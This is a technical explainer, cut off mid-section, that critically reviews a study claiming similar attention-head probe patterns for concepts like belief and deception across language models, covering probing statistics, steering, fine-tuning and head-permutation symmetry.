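# Do concept-specific attention-head patterns recur across language models, and what does that imply for probing?

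## What is an attention head, and what does a probe on one measure?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all widely used models are transformers, whose layers contain many small parallel units called attention heads. A model of modest size has about a thousand of them. Researchers who study the insides of these models often train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on each head's output to find out which heads carry information about a concept such as belief or deception. In *From Imitation to Introspection*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this for four models and reported that the results for the same concept looked similar across models. The significance of this similarity depends on what a head is and what a probe can detect.

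### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score for every possible next token.

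### What one head computes

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads side by side. Write $x_j$ for the stream at token $j$. A head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a value vector $v_j$ that is much shorter than the stream, often 64 or 128 numbers. For the current token $i$ it then mixes the values of that token and all earlier ones, with weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. Finally it multiplies the mixture by an output matrix $W_O$, which brings it back to the length of the stream:

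$$v_j = W_V x_j, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O\, r_i$$

The weights come from two more vectors, a query computed from the current token and a key computed from each token the head can read. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight on that token. In "Anna rang the post office because she", a head at "she" might put most of its weight on "Anna" and so carry information about Anna to "she". The value and output matrices determine what information the head passes on from the tokens it reads.

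With $H$ heads in a layer, the attention part changes the stream like this:

$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)}\, r_i^{(h)}$$

The feed-forward part then adds a vector of its own. Since heads in the same layer do not depend on one another, it makes sense to speak of the output of a single head, and to study or delete it alone. (The effects of the heads on the model's answer do not simply add up, because later layers process the sum in nonlinear ways.)

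### Grouped-query attention: when heads share parts

In the formulas above, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Most current models instead use grouped-query attention, according to *HydraHead* (2026), a paper on attention design. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced this scheme, which divides a layer's query heads into groups and has each group share one key head and one value head. The aim was to speed up text generation, since a model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step, and sharing them leaves less to load. In a large T5 model, switching to eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score over seven datasets fell only from 47.2 to 47.1.

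This makes "one head" ambiguous. Qwen2.5-7B, an example from *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026), has 28 layers, each with 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads, so it has 784 query heads but 112 key-value heads. The query head is the natural unit for probing because each has its own attention weights and its own slice of the output matrix. *TransMLA* (2025) accordingly writes the output of a grouped layer as a sum over query heads. But in this model, each group of seven neighbouring query heads mixes the same value vectors in different proportions, so high probe scores on all seven are weaker evidence than high scores on seven heads with separate value vectors. The ambiguity matters even more for deletion because, as Venkatesh points out, deleting one key-value head disturbs every query head that shares it.

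### What instruction tuning does to a base model

The first and longest stage of training uses large amounts of ordinary text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. After the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base produces "George W. Bush" and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

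Instruction tuning produces this change by training the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. Developers usually follow it with training on human preferences and, more recently, with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes an early version of this process, in which OpenAI tuned GPT-3 first on demonstrations and then on people's rankings of its outputs. Evaluators preferred responses from a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the untuned GPT-3, which has 175 billion. People generally call a model an "instruct" model if it has been through some or all of these stages.

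This kind of tuning changes the numbers inside the matrices but not the layout. A base model and its tuned version have the same layers and heads, so "layer 14, head 18" refers to the same component in both. How much their internal vectors differ depends on the input text. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version produced similar vectors at corresponding depths on web text, but diverged in the later layers on instructions.

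### Training a probe on a head

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a probe as a separate classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal vectors. The probe does not change the model. The version for attention heads follows *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). Suppose the concept is urgency and a toy model has four layers of four heads each.

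1. Write 500 short messages, 250 urgent and 250 not, and label them.
2. Run each message through the model and save the mixture $r$ of every head at the last token. A token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, which leaves the last one as the only position with access to the whole message.
3. For one head, fit a linear classifier on 400 of the messages. It learns a weight for each number in $r$ (the list $\theta$) and a constant $b$, and computes $p = \sigma(\theta \cdot r + b)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If $p$ is above one half, the classifier predicts "urgent".
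4. Score it on the 100 messages that it has not seen, and repeat for the other 15 heads.

Say the probe on layer 2, head 2 gets 91 of the 100 right. With balanced labels, guessing would get about 50, so this head's output clearly separates urgent messages from the rest.

A probe's accuracy should be compared with the score a classifier would get by always giving the most common answer, which is not always 50%. Li and colleagues probed LLaMA-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They combined each question with true and false answers to make 5,918 question-answer pairs, and kept a fifth of the pairs for scoring. Many heads did no better than chance, while the best, the 18th head of the 14th layer, reached 83.3%. The paper gives 50% as the baseline, but the questions have on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers, so a classifier that always said "false"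 would be right about 56% of the time. The best head is far above both figures, but a head at 57% would look informative only against the 50% baseline.

A more serious worry is that the probe may have learned something other than the concept. If most of the urgent messages happen to contain the word "today", a probe can score well by detecting "today", and testing it on held-out messages with the same quirk won't reveal the problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that a probe for harmful requests on the model Gemma-3-4b-it scored 99.6% on data from its own source but only 29.5% and 34.2% on two other collections of harmful requests. One known safeguard, which Belinkov reviews, is a control task, in which the probe is retrained on the same examples with random labels. Any accuracy it achieves there comes from memorising. However, the control was designed for properties of single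 words, and it is less clear how to apply it to a property of a whole message, such as urgency. It also would not catch the "today" problem, because the word really does correlate with the true labels in that data.

### From scores to a head map and a depth profile

The toy model's sixteen scores, in per cent, form a grid called the head map, with one cell per head. Papers usually print it in colour, with brighter or darker cells for better scores.

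| Layer | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Layer average | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 51 | 49 | 52 | 51 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 55 | 91 | 53 | 61 | 65 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 72 | 58 | 66 | 64 | 65 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 54 | 57 | 52 | 53 | 54 | 1.00 |

The last two columns give the depth profile, which is the average score of each layer plotted against the layer's number divided by the number of layers. This division puts a 28-layer model and an 80-layer model on the same axis. The profile here rises in the middle and falls at the end, but it doesn't show how scores vary within a layer. Layers 2 and 3 have the same average, but layer 2's comes mostly from one high-scoring head, while layer 3's comes from four heads with middling scores. Two models can therefore have the same depth profile but quite different head maps.

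The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 2 of one model has no special relation to head 2 of another. Li and colleagues sort each row of their map by accuracy, so each column shows a rank rather than a particular head.

Small differences between cells are often due to chance. On 100 balanced test messages, the score of a head that carries no information about the concept has a standard deviation of 5 points, so a score of 55% could easily be luck. Larger grids produce higher scores by chance. If a model had a thousand such heads and their scores varied independently, the highest score would be about 66%. A few bright cells in a large grid are only interesting if they exceed that score or stay bright on new data.

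### What a "lit" head is

A lit head in such a map is one whose output predicts the label, whether or not the head is strongly active. Suppose one head produces the vector (9, 9) for every message, urgent or not. A probe on it scores 50%, despite the large output. Another head produces (0.1, 0.3) for urgent messages and (0.1, −0.3) for the others, and a probe on it scores 100%. Strong activity and high probe accuracy are easy to confuse because Chen and colleagues describe high probe accuracy as "activation", a word that elsewhere in the field means the numbers themselves.

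The model may not use the information a probe finds. The probe is trained after the model, and its score doesn't depend on what later layers do with the head's output. For example, a head may pass along the word "today" for grammatical reasons, and a probe will detect urgency from it even if the model treats urgent messages like any others. Belinkov reviews experiments with mixed results. In one, researchers used a probe to adjust a model's internal vectors and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement, which suggests that the model did use the information the probe had found. In another, researchers removed properties such as part of speech from the vectors and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much.

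### Reading and intervening

To find out whether a head matters, one has to change it and see whether the model's output changes. The simplest way is ablation, which removes the head's contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which sets the head's output to zero, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a model. In the toy case, one would replace the output of layer 2, head 2 with its average over all 500 messages and check whether the model still responds differently to urgent ones.

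Removing almost any part of a model can do some harm, so an ablation needs a comparison. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned, for instance that Lionel Messi plays basketball. They suppressed the five heads that seemed most responsible for following the prompt. In three base models, this reduced the share of cases in which the model went along with the false statement by 31, 41 and 83 percentage points. Ablating five random heads from the late layers left that share nearly unchanged. Without this control, the drop could have been an ordinary effect of damaging late layers.

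A null result from removing a head is harder to interpret, because some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual head is missing. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A head that normally produces most of an effect can therefore look minor when it is removed.

Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another, is more selective than ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts and three runs. In the first run, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the experimenter saves the activations. In the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation replaced by its counterpart from the first run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried information about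 which landmark it was. The replacement preserves what the two prompts share, such as the English language and the question of location, whereas ablation would remove that information too.

The direction of copying also matters. Take a prompt on which the model performs a task and a corrupted one on which it fails. Copying a head's output from the working run into the failing one tests whether that head is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour needs it. The two tests can give different results. If the task requires both head A and head B, restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either head is enough on its own, restoring A restores the behaviour, but corrupting A alone doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the results of both tests apply only to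 the kind of prompts the experimenter chose.

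## What did the study that reported recurring patterns measure?

The comparison of attention heads comes from a paper by Chen and colleagues about self-consciousness in language models. They chose ten concepts that they associate with self-consciousness, tested how well ten models answer questions about them, and trained probes on the heads of four of these models. They then tried to improve the answers by changing the heads' outputs, and finally fine-tuned one model on two of the concepts.

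Chen and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in October 2024 and published a revised version in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2025. The revision adds full sample prompts for all ten concepts and a short paragraph that derives the 50% baseline from the two-choice format. It also changes "self-consciousness level" to "performance" in the title of the chart of test scores. The passage about similar patterns across models did not change.

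### Ten concepts and 11,097 questions

The concepts come from a framework by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, who distinguish the ability to make information available for recall, decisions and reports from the ability to monitor one's own computations. Chen and colleagues place situational awareness, sequential planning, belief and intention under the first ability and the remaining six concepts under the second. They formally define each concept in terms of an agent's decisions and their consequences. For example, an agent believes a statement if it decides as it would after observing that the statement is true.

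The researchers took existing question collections and turned each question into a choice between two answers. The last column of the table gives the shape they assigned to each concept's depth profile.

| Concept | Source | Questions | What a question asks | Profile shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness | SAD | 1,000 | What a language model should do or expect, given what it is | Fallback |
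| Sequential planning | PlanBench | 785 | Whether a given plan is valid | Flat |
| Belief | FanToM | 870 | What a character believes after missing part of a conversation | Camelback |
| Intention | IntentionQA | 1,000 | Why a customer bought certain products | Fallback |
| Self reflection | FanToM | 870 | What the character would believe after hearing all of it | Camelback |
| Self improve | PlanBench | 785 | Which of two plans works, after another plan failed | Oscillatory |
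| Deception | TruthfulQA | 817 | Which of two answers is true, where one is a common misconception | Fallback |
| Known knowns | PopQA-TP | 3,350 | Who directed, wrote or composed something, in several wordings | Fallback |
| Known unknowns | SelfAware | 1,000 | Whether the model knows the answer to an unanswerable question | Oscillatory |
| Harm | WMDP | 620 | A technical question from biological, chemical or computer security | Fallback |

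### One probe for every head

The per-head probe began as a steering tool. Li and colleagues wanted to make a model's answers more truthful by adjusting a few of its attention heads, which they chose by probe accuracy. They studied only one concept, and their head map came from one model, LLaMA-7B.

Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to ten concepts in four models. They built prompts from a question followed by a correct or an incorrect answer, saved each attention head's output at the last token, and randomly split the data 4:1 into training and test sets. Then they trained a linear classifier on each head to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct has 1,280, InternLM2.5-20B-Chat has 2,304 and Llama3.1-70B-Instruct has 5,120, for a total of 97,280 classifiers across the ten concepts.

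The labels come from the answer key, not from the model's own answers. A head can therefore separate right from wrong answers even in a model that usually picks the wrong one. Li and colleagues found such a gap on TruthfulQA, where probes on LLaMA-7B were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's generated answers.

They also tested a probe that received the outputs of all heads at once. It scored 84.4%, hardly more than the 83.3% of the best single head. The other heads added almost nothing that a linear classifier could use, so most of the bright cells in a map with many bright cells probably repeat the same information.

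### Four profile shapes and a claim of similarity

Chen and colleagues averaged the probe accuracies in each layer and plotted them against relative depth, with one curve per model. They sorted the ten concepts into four shapes:

- Camelback profiles are high in the middle layers and low in both the early and the late ones.
- The flat profile is even across all layers.
- Oscillatory profiles are high in the middle and go up and down in the late layers.
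- Fallback profiles are high in the middle and level off in the late layers.

The paper's main claim about models is that different models show "relatively similar activation patterns" for the same concept. It suggests that the similarity may arise because all four models are decoder-only transformers (models in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens) and process the same dataset for a given concept. A footnote allows for exceptions and deviations by individual models but lists none. The appendix, which includes the full head maps, instead describes the patterns as similar despite differences in scale and architecture.

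Chen's team drew all of these conclusions by looking at the plots, and it reports no correlation or other coefficient for how similar two curves or two maps are. It does not compare the probes with probes trained on random labels, or repeat the random split to see how much the curves change. The shaded bands in the plots show how much the heads within a layer differ from one another. They are not error bars, so overlapping bands do not mean that two models' averages agree within the margin of error.

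The shapes are also less distinct than one would expect from their names. Accuracy is high in the middle layers for nine of the ten concepts, all except sequential planning. The three shapes that describe these nine concepts differ mainly in how accuracy changes after the middle layers. Two models may both peak in the middle for belief because models of this kind peak there for almost anything, in which case the resemblance has little to do with belief. Chen's team does say that a single model's patterns differ between concepts, but without a measure of similarity we can't tell whether two models' belief curves resemble each other more than one model's belief curve resembles the other's intention curve.

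Shared architecture is at best a partial explanation for the recurring patterns. It is the same for all ten concepts, so it cannot account for the differences between them, which must come from the data or from what the models learned to do with it. The study also did not probe any model with a different kind of design for comparison.

In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Chen and colleagues found that most concepts become distinguishable in layers 10 to 16 of 32 and less so from layer 17 on. They suggest that the decline may reflect the model's limited grasp of the abstract essence of these concepts, citing earlier work that associates deep layers with meaning. The best truthfulness head that Li's team found in LLaMA-7B, which also has 32 layers, is in layer 14.

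A more ordinary explanation for the later heads' low scores is that the residual stream already carries the information. A probe on a head detects what that head adds to the stream. Information added by a middle layer stays there unless a later component cancels it, so later heads don't have to add it again. The stream could therefore still separate correct from incorrect answers through the last layer, but testing this would require a probe on the stream itself.

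### Does the label stand for the concept?

In all ten datasets, the probe's two classes are correct and incorrect answers. Whether this distinction relates to the named concept depends on the questions, and the samples that Chen and colleagues print give little reason to think it does.

The sample question for harm supposes that Eve has generated a Bitcoin key pair matching someone else's, and asks what she can now do. The options are that she can transfer the victim's bitcoins or that she controls most of the network's computing power. Both describe something harmful, but only the first is right about how Bitcoin works, so a head with a high score here carries information about whether a technical answer is correct.

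The gap between definition and data is wider for deception. Under the formal definition, an agent deceives another if it intentionally gets the other to believe a false statement that it does not itself believe. The sample question is about which popular drink science has shown to prolong life by decades, and the answer choices are kombucha and no drink at all. Nobody in the prompt is trying to mislead anyone. The false answer comes from the dataset, so the model has no intention to deceive that a probe could detect.

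Li and colleagues used the same collection to study truthfulness, and they stress that it covers only one aspect of truth, the avoidance of common misconceptions. So the head map for "deception" would be a risky guide to where a model represents its own deceiving.

The questions for known unknowns have a different flaw. Chen and colleagues took only the unanswerable questions from SelfAware and offered "I know" and "I do not know" as answers. "I do not know" is therefore always correct, and a classifier can score perfectly by detecting the word "not". To make a probe use the question, the set would also need answerable questions, for which "I know" is correct. The order of the options could be a second shortcut. They describe randomising it for belief but do not mention doing so for known unknowns.

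The different profile shapes are some evidence for the concept reading. If all ten probes picked up one general signal of correctness, one might expect ten similar curves, and sequential planning at least looks different from the rest. But judging whether an answer is correct involves different tasks in each dataset. It may require recalling who produced a film, keeping track of who left a conversation, or checking a plan step by step, and a model could complete these tasks at different depths without representing the concepts as such. Chen's team does not report training a probe on one dataset and testing it on another, which would be a direct check. If a deception probe also worked on the harm questions, that would favour a general correctness signal.

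### Concepts that share a source

Two pairs of concepts use the same source collection, and comparing them gives a hint of what determines a profile's shape.

Belief and self reflection are each tested with 870 questions from FanToM, and both have camelback profiles. In the sample question for belief, Gianna leaves a conversation about pets and returns later, and the question is what she believes about the part she missed. In one answer she doesn't know about one pet's training, and in the other she is fully informed. In the sample question for self reflection, Fernando has also missed part of a conversation, but the question is what he would believe if he had been there throughout. The two answers again differ in whether he is informed or unaware.

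Judging from the questions, the right answer should be the uninformed one for Gianna and the informed one for Fernando. This reversal doesn't matter to a linear classifier, which can attach either label to either side of its boundary. If the other questions follow the same pattern, a head that encodes whether the answer describes someone as ignorant would score well on both concepts. The shared shape would then come from the similar text, and would not be evidence that models represent belief and self-reflection in the same way. The two concepts may still depend on the same ability, tracking who knows what, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

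Sequential planning and self improve each use 785 questions from PlanBench, but the shape is flat for sequential planning and oscillatory for self improve. Drawing questions from the same source therefore does not guarantee the same shape. The form of the questions may explain the difference.

The sample for sequential planning gives a plan for delivering a package, in which someone loads it into an airplane and unloads it in another city without the airplane ever flying there. The question is whether the plan is valid, so "Yes" is correct after a valid plan and "No" is correct after an invalid one. Suppose that both kinds of plan are equally common and that each appears with both answers. Then a probe can do no better than chance on a head that carries only the answer word or only the validity of the plan. A high score requires a head whose output already combines the two. If the models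 are bad at checking plans, no layer will have such heads, and the profile will be flat. Chen and colleagues do count the concept with the flat profile among those with weak representations.

In the sample for "self improve", both answers are plans for moving blocks, with the same ten moves in different orders. The wrong plan starts by putting down a block when the hand is empty, so a reader can reject it from its first line without considering the goal. That error is much easier for a probe to detect than whether a plan is valid. The difference in shape may therefore reflect two question formats more than two mental abilities.

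Both comparisons suggest that the prompt text is an important cause of the shapes. But they are only two cases, and they rely on one printed sample per concept.

### How high can an uninformative head score?

A random split of 785 questions leaves 157 for testing, so the score of an uninformative head has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{157}} \approx 0.040,$$

or 4 percentage points. Chen and colleagues mark the 100 best heads in every map. In Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, with its 1,024 heads, these are roughly the top tenth. If every head were uninformative and the scores varied independently, the top tenth would begin about 1.3 standard errors above the average, at 55%. The best head of all would be about 3.25 standard errors above it, at 63%.

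Because the number of marked heads is fixed at 100, a mark means something different in each model. The table shows the calculation for all four models, using the same 157 test items.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Share of heads marked | Lowest marked score by luck | Best score by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 × 32 | 9.8% | 55% | 63% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 40 × 32 | 7.8% | 56% | 63% |
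| InternLM2.5-20B-Chat | 48 × 48 | 4.3% | 57% | 64% |
| Llama3.1-70B-Instruct | 80 × 64 | 2.0% | 58% | 65% |

Dataset size also matters. The harm dataset leaves only 124 test items, so the best of 1,024 uninformative heads would score about 65% by chance. Known knowns leaves 670 test items, which lowers that score to 56%. A cell at 60% is therefore unremarkable in the harm map but hard to attribute to chance in the known knowns map. Both maps use the same colour scale, from 50% to 80%.

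These figures assume one prompt per question. Chen's team does not state whether each question appears once, with either a correct or an incorrect answer, or twice, with one of each. If each appears twice, the 785 questions give 1,570 prompts, of which 314 are for testing. The standard error then falls to 2.8 points, the marked heads in the 8B model start at about 54%, and the best head reaches 59%.

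The standard error also depends on whether the classifier gives the same verdict on both prompts of a question. If it does, it gets exactly one of them right, so the pair adds no chance variation. If it always gives opposite verdicts, it gets both right or both wrong, and the standard error is back at 4 points when the test set consists of whole pairs.

The assumption that heads vary independently is also too simple. All probes for a concept are tested on the same questions, and neighbouring heads may share value vectors under grouped-query attention, so their errors will tend to be correlated. Probes can also respond to the same accidental cue in the data, which would raise accuracy for many heads across several models. The calculation accounts only for chance in the choice of test items.

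The depth profiles are more reliable than the maps. Averaging 32 independent heads reduces a standard error of 4 points to 0.7, and averaging 64 reduces it to 0.5. Even allowing for correlated errors, a broad rise of many points in the middle layers is unlikely to be due to chance. The small oscillations in the late layers that distinguish one shape from another are more doubtful, because errors shared by the heads of a layer do not average out. The rise in the middle layers is therefore the best-supported part of the similarity claim, and the individual marked heads are the least supported.

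### Questions on both sides of the split

A random split can also put closely related prompts into both the training and the test data. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they kept the prompts for a question together.

If each question appears with both a true and a false answer, splitting a pair between the training and test data can lower accuracy. Suppose the kombucha question is in the training data with its true answer, labelled "correct", and in the test data with its false answer. A classifier that associates the topic with that label will call the false answer correct too. Memorising questions then pushes accuracy below 50%, so this kind of leak would not create bright cells by itself.

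Paraphrases, which make up the known-knowns data, are a bigger danger. The sample includes three wordings of a question about who produced the film *Kaaki Sattai*. The correct answer is Dhanush each time, but the wrong answer is always a different person. If one wording is in the training data and another is in the test data, a classifier can get the test item right because it has learned to associate "Dhanush" with "correct". Its score then partly measures memory for names. Each question has up to ten rewordings, so splitting the data without grouping them would separate many of them.

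The study that introduced the method has a related weakness. Li and colleagues describe a random split of question-answer pairs, with about seven pairs per question. Most questions in their scoring set would also have been in the training set with other answers, and true answers to the same question are often similar. But for the steering experiments, they tested on questions they had not used to find the directions.

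### Steering three of the models

Chen and colleagues tested whether the heads' information affects behaviour by changing head outputs while the model was answering. They used Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12 billion parameters) and Llama3.1-70B-Instruct, with one concept for each profile shape: belief, intention, known unknowns and sequential planning.

They compared two ways of choosing the change. Mass mean shift takes the average output of a head for correct answers, $a^+$, and for incorrect ones, $a^-$, and adds a multiple of the difference:

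$$\Delta h = \alpha\,(a^+ - a^-)$$

Probe weight direction instead moves the output along the probe's learned weights, the direction in which the probe's confidence in "correct" rises fastest. The strength $\alpha$ ranged from 5 to 35, and $\alpha = 0$ meant no change.

Neither method improved performance for most models and concepts. Small changes, up to a strength of 5, sometimes helped where the representation was strong, as in the oscillatory group. From 15 upwards the changes did serious damage to most models, which reacted differently:

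- The 8B model was sensitive to both methods, and its accuracy fell markedly as the strength increased.
- Mistral-Nemo lost most under mass mean shift, where its accuracy on intention and belief sometimes fell to zero. Probe weight direction affected it less.
- The 70B model was the most stable overall, and it too reacted less to probe weight direction than to mass mean shift.

An accuracy of zero on two-choice questions is odd, because guessing would get about half of them right. Only exact matches with the expected answer counted as correct, so the model most likely stopped producing answers in the required form. If so, the experiment damaged the model's ability to respond and provides little evidence about belief or intention.

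The results fit poorly with the much-cited success of the original method. Li and colleagues raised LLaMA-7B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3% with mass mean shift and to 34.8% with probe weight direction. A shift in a random direction gave 31.2%, which shows that the gain depended on the direction. But those scores were for open-ended answers. On multiple-choice questions, the format Chen's team used throughout, mass mean shift raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 28.8%. Li's team also found that the combined score first rises and then falls as the shift gets stronger.

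Chen and colleagues took their range of strengths from Li and colleagues' earlier study, but the two studies measure strength on different scales. In the earlier study, an $\alpha$ of 15 moved any head's output by 15 standard deviations, measured along the chosen direction. In the formula above, it moves the output by 15 times the distance between the two averages. That is 7.5 standard deviations for a head whose averages are half a standard deviation apart, and 30 for a head whose averages are two standard deviations apart. With bell-shaped distributions, a probe would score about 60% on the first head and about 84% on the second. The same $\alpha$ therefore moves the most informative heads furthest, by amounts that differ between concepts and models.

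Chen and colleagues do not report how many heads they changed, which weakens their conclusion that larger models resist manipulation better. Changing 48 heads in each model, the number Li's team settled on, would affect 4.7% of the heads in the 8B model but only 0.9% in the 70B model. The larger model could then look robust simply because a smaller share of its heads was changed. Chen's team also did not test a random direction for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the concepts.

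The steering experiment adds no support for recurring patterns beyond the probe scores. If models with similar profiles used the information in similar ways, we might expect them to react similarly to steering, but these three did not. However, the scales were unequal and the number of heads was not reported, so the differences are not strong evidence against a shared mechanism.

### Fine-tuning changes the pattern

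After steering failed, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct separately on belief and on sequential planning. They used 670 further questions from FanToM for belief and 1,700 from PlanBench for planning, and kept a fifth of each for testing. They trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. Accuracy improved on both concepts.

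The head maps also changed, with probe accuracy rising most clearly in the deepest layers, 30 to 32. For belief it also rose in the middle layers, while for planning it rose mainly in the deeper ones. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the fine-tuned model captures the meaning of the concepts better. But the training questions had the same source and format as the test questions, so the model may have become better at this type of question without changing how it represents belief or planning in general.

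Either way, the result counts against the idea that architecture explains the similarity between models. The fine-tuned model has the same layers and heads as before, but its pattern for the same concept changed after training on a few hundred examples. Architecture may limit which patterns are possible, but training evidently helps determine which ones a model develops.

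## What would make two models' head patterns the same?

Chen and colleagues describe the patterns of different models as similar, but "the same pattern" could mean any of four things. From most to least literal, they are:

- The same positions. The informative heads are in the same cells of both grids. If layer 14, head 18 predicts the label in one model, it also does so in the other.
- The same roles. Both models have heads that do the same job, such as copying a character's name to the token where the answer begins, but these heads can be anywhere in the grid.
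- The same depth profile. Average probe accuracy rises and falls at the same relative depths, whichever heads are responsible.
- The same causal part. Removing or replacing certain heads changes a behaviour in one model, and doing the same to their counterparts changes it in the same way in the other.

If the heads were in identical positions in two models, the models' profiles would also be identical, but otherwise one kind of similarity is little evidence of another. Two models could both have a name-copying head, one at a third of its depth and the other at two thirds. Their profiles could also match even if the middle layers of one model recognise typical answer words while those of the other compare the answer with the question.

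The four-model comparison could only show whether the models' depth profiles were similar, because Chen's team plotted no other quantity for all four on a common axis. The models' head maps have different numbers of rows and columns, so the cells don't line up. Probe accuracy doesn't identify a head's role either, because a head that recognises answer words and a head that checks plans may both score 80%. Chen's team steered three of the models but did not test whether corresponding heads had corresponding effects.

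### Why head numbers mean nothing between models

The attention part of a layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Take a layer with three heads whose outputs at some token are $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$. If we swap all the matrices of the first two heads, the layer computes $o_2 + o_1 + o_3$, which is the same vector as before. Every later layer then receives the same input, and the model gives the same score to every possible next token. For any reordering $\sigma$ of the $H$ heads,

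$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(\sigma(h))}\, r_i^{(\sigma(h))} \;=\; \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^{(h)}\, r_i^{(h)}$$

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), which is about combining separately trained models, also derives the result that reordering a layer's attention heads doesn't change what the model computes, since it "only reorders the summands". Each layer can have its own order, as *LEMON* (2026) notes in developing a misbehaviour monitor that must work on the attention maps of unfamiliar models. A layer with 32 heads has about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ possible orders.

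Grouped-query attention restricts which heads can be swapped, because a query head has to stay with the key and value heads it uses. *LEMON* therefore permits reordering only among query heads that share the same key and value heads. Whole groups can also be swapped if their key and value heads move with them, so the head numbering is still arbitrary.

Training normally doesn't tie a role to a particular head index. The heads in a layer start with random weights drawn in the same way, and small differences between those weights determine which head develops which role. Even if two training runs produced functionally identical layers of 32 heads, a given head would have only a 1 in 32 chance of having the same index in both. Some designs are exceptions, such as BLOOM, which gives each head in a layer a different built-in preference for nearby tokens. A base model and its tuned version don't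 have this problem, since tuning starts from heads that already have their roles.

The numbers inside a head are arbitrary too. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that a head's effect depends only on certain products of its matrices. One can multiply $W_V$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and undo the change in $W_O$:

$$W_V' = M W_V, \qquad W_O' = W_O M^{-1}, \qquad r_i' = M r_i, \qquad W_O' r_i' = W_O r_i$$

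The mixture $r$, which the probe reads, has changed, but the head's output has not. If a probe with weights $\theta$ works on $r$, a probe with weights $\theta M^{-1}$ works equally well on $r'$. So it makes sense to compare the accuracies of probes on two models' heads, at least if the training method doesn't favour one set of coordinates much over another. It doesn't make sense to compare the probes' individual weights, because they depend on the coordinates.

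When models differ in size, even their grids of layers and heads don't match. Layer 14 of 32 in Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is at the same relative depth (0.44) as layer 35 of 80 in the 70B model. But the 70B model has 64 heads in that layer and the 8B model has 32, so the 70B model's head 50 has no counterpart. Matching layers by relative depth is also a convention. It assumes that a deeper model stretches every stage of processing evenly, but the extra layers might all be added at one stage.

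Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, avoid the problem by never comparing head coordinates across architectures or checkpoints. They tested whether each of six multilingual models uses the same heads for subject-verb agreement in different languages, such as choosing between Spanish *hablo* ("I speak") and *hablas* ("you speak"). In each model, they copied one head's output at a time from a prompt with one pronoun into a prompt with another, and measured how far this restored the verb form that fits the first pronoun. This gave a grid of causal effects for each language. They then correlated the grids of two languages within the same model, where a head number refers to the same component in both grids, and combined only the resulting correlations across models.

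### Measures of similarity

Researchers can compare models with several measures, each of which discards some information. The simplest is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads that two sets $A$ and $B$ have in common by the number that belong to either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

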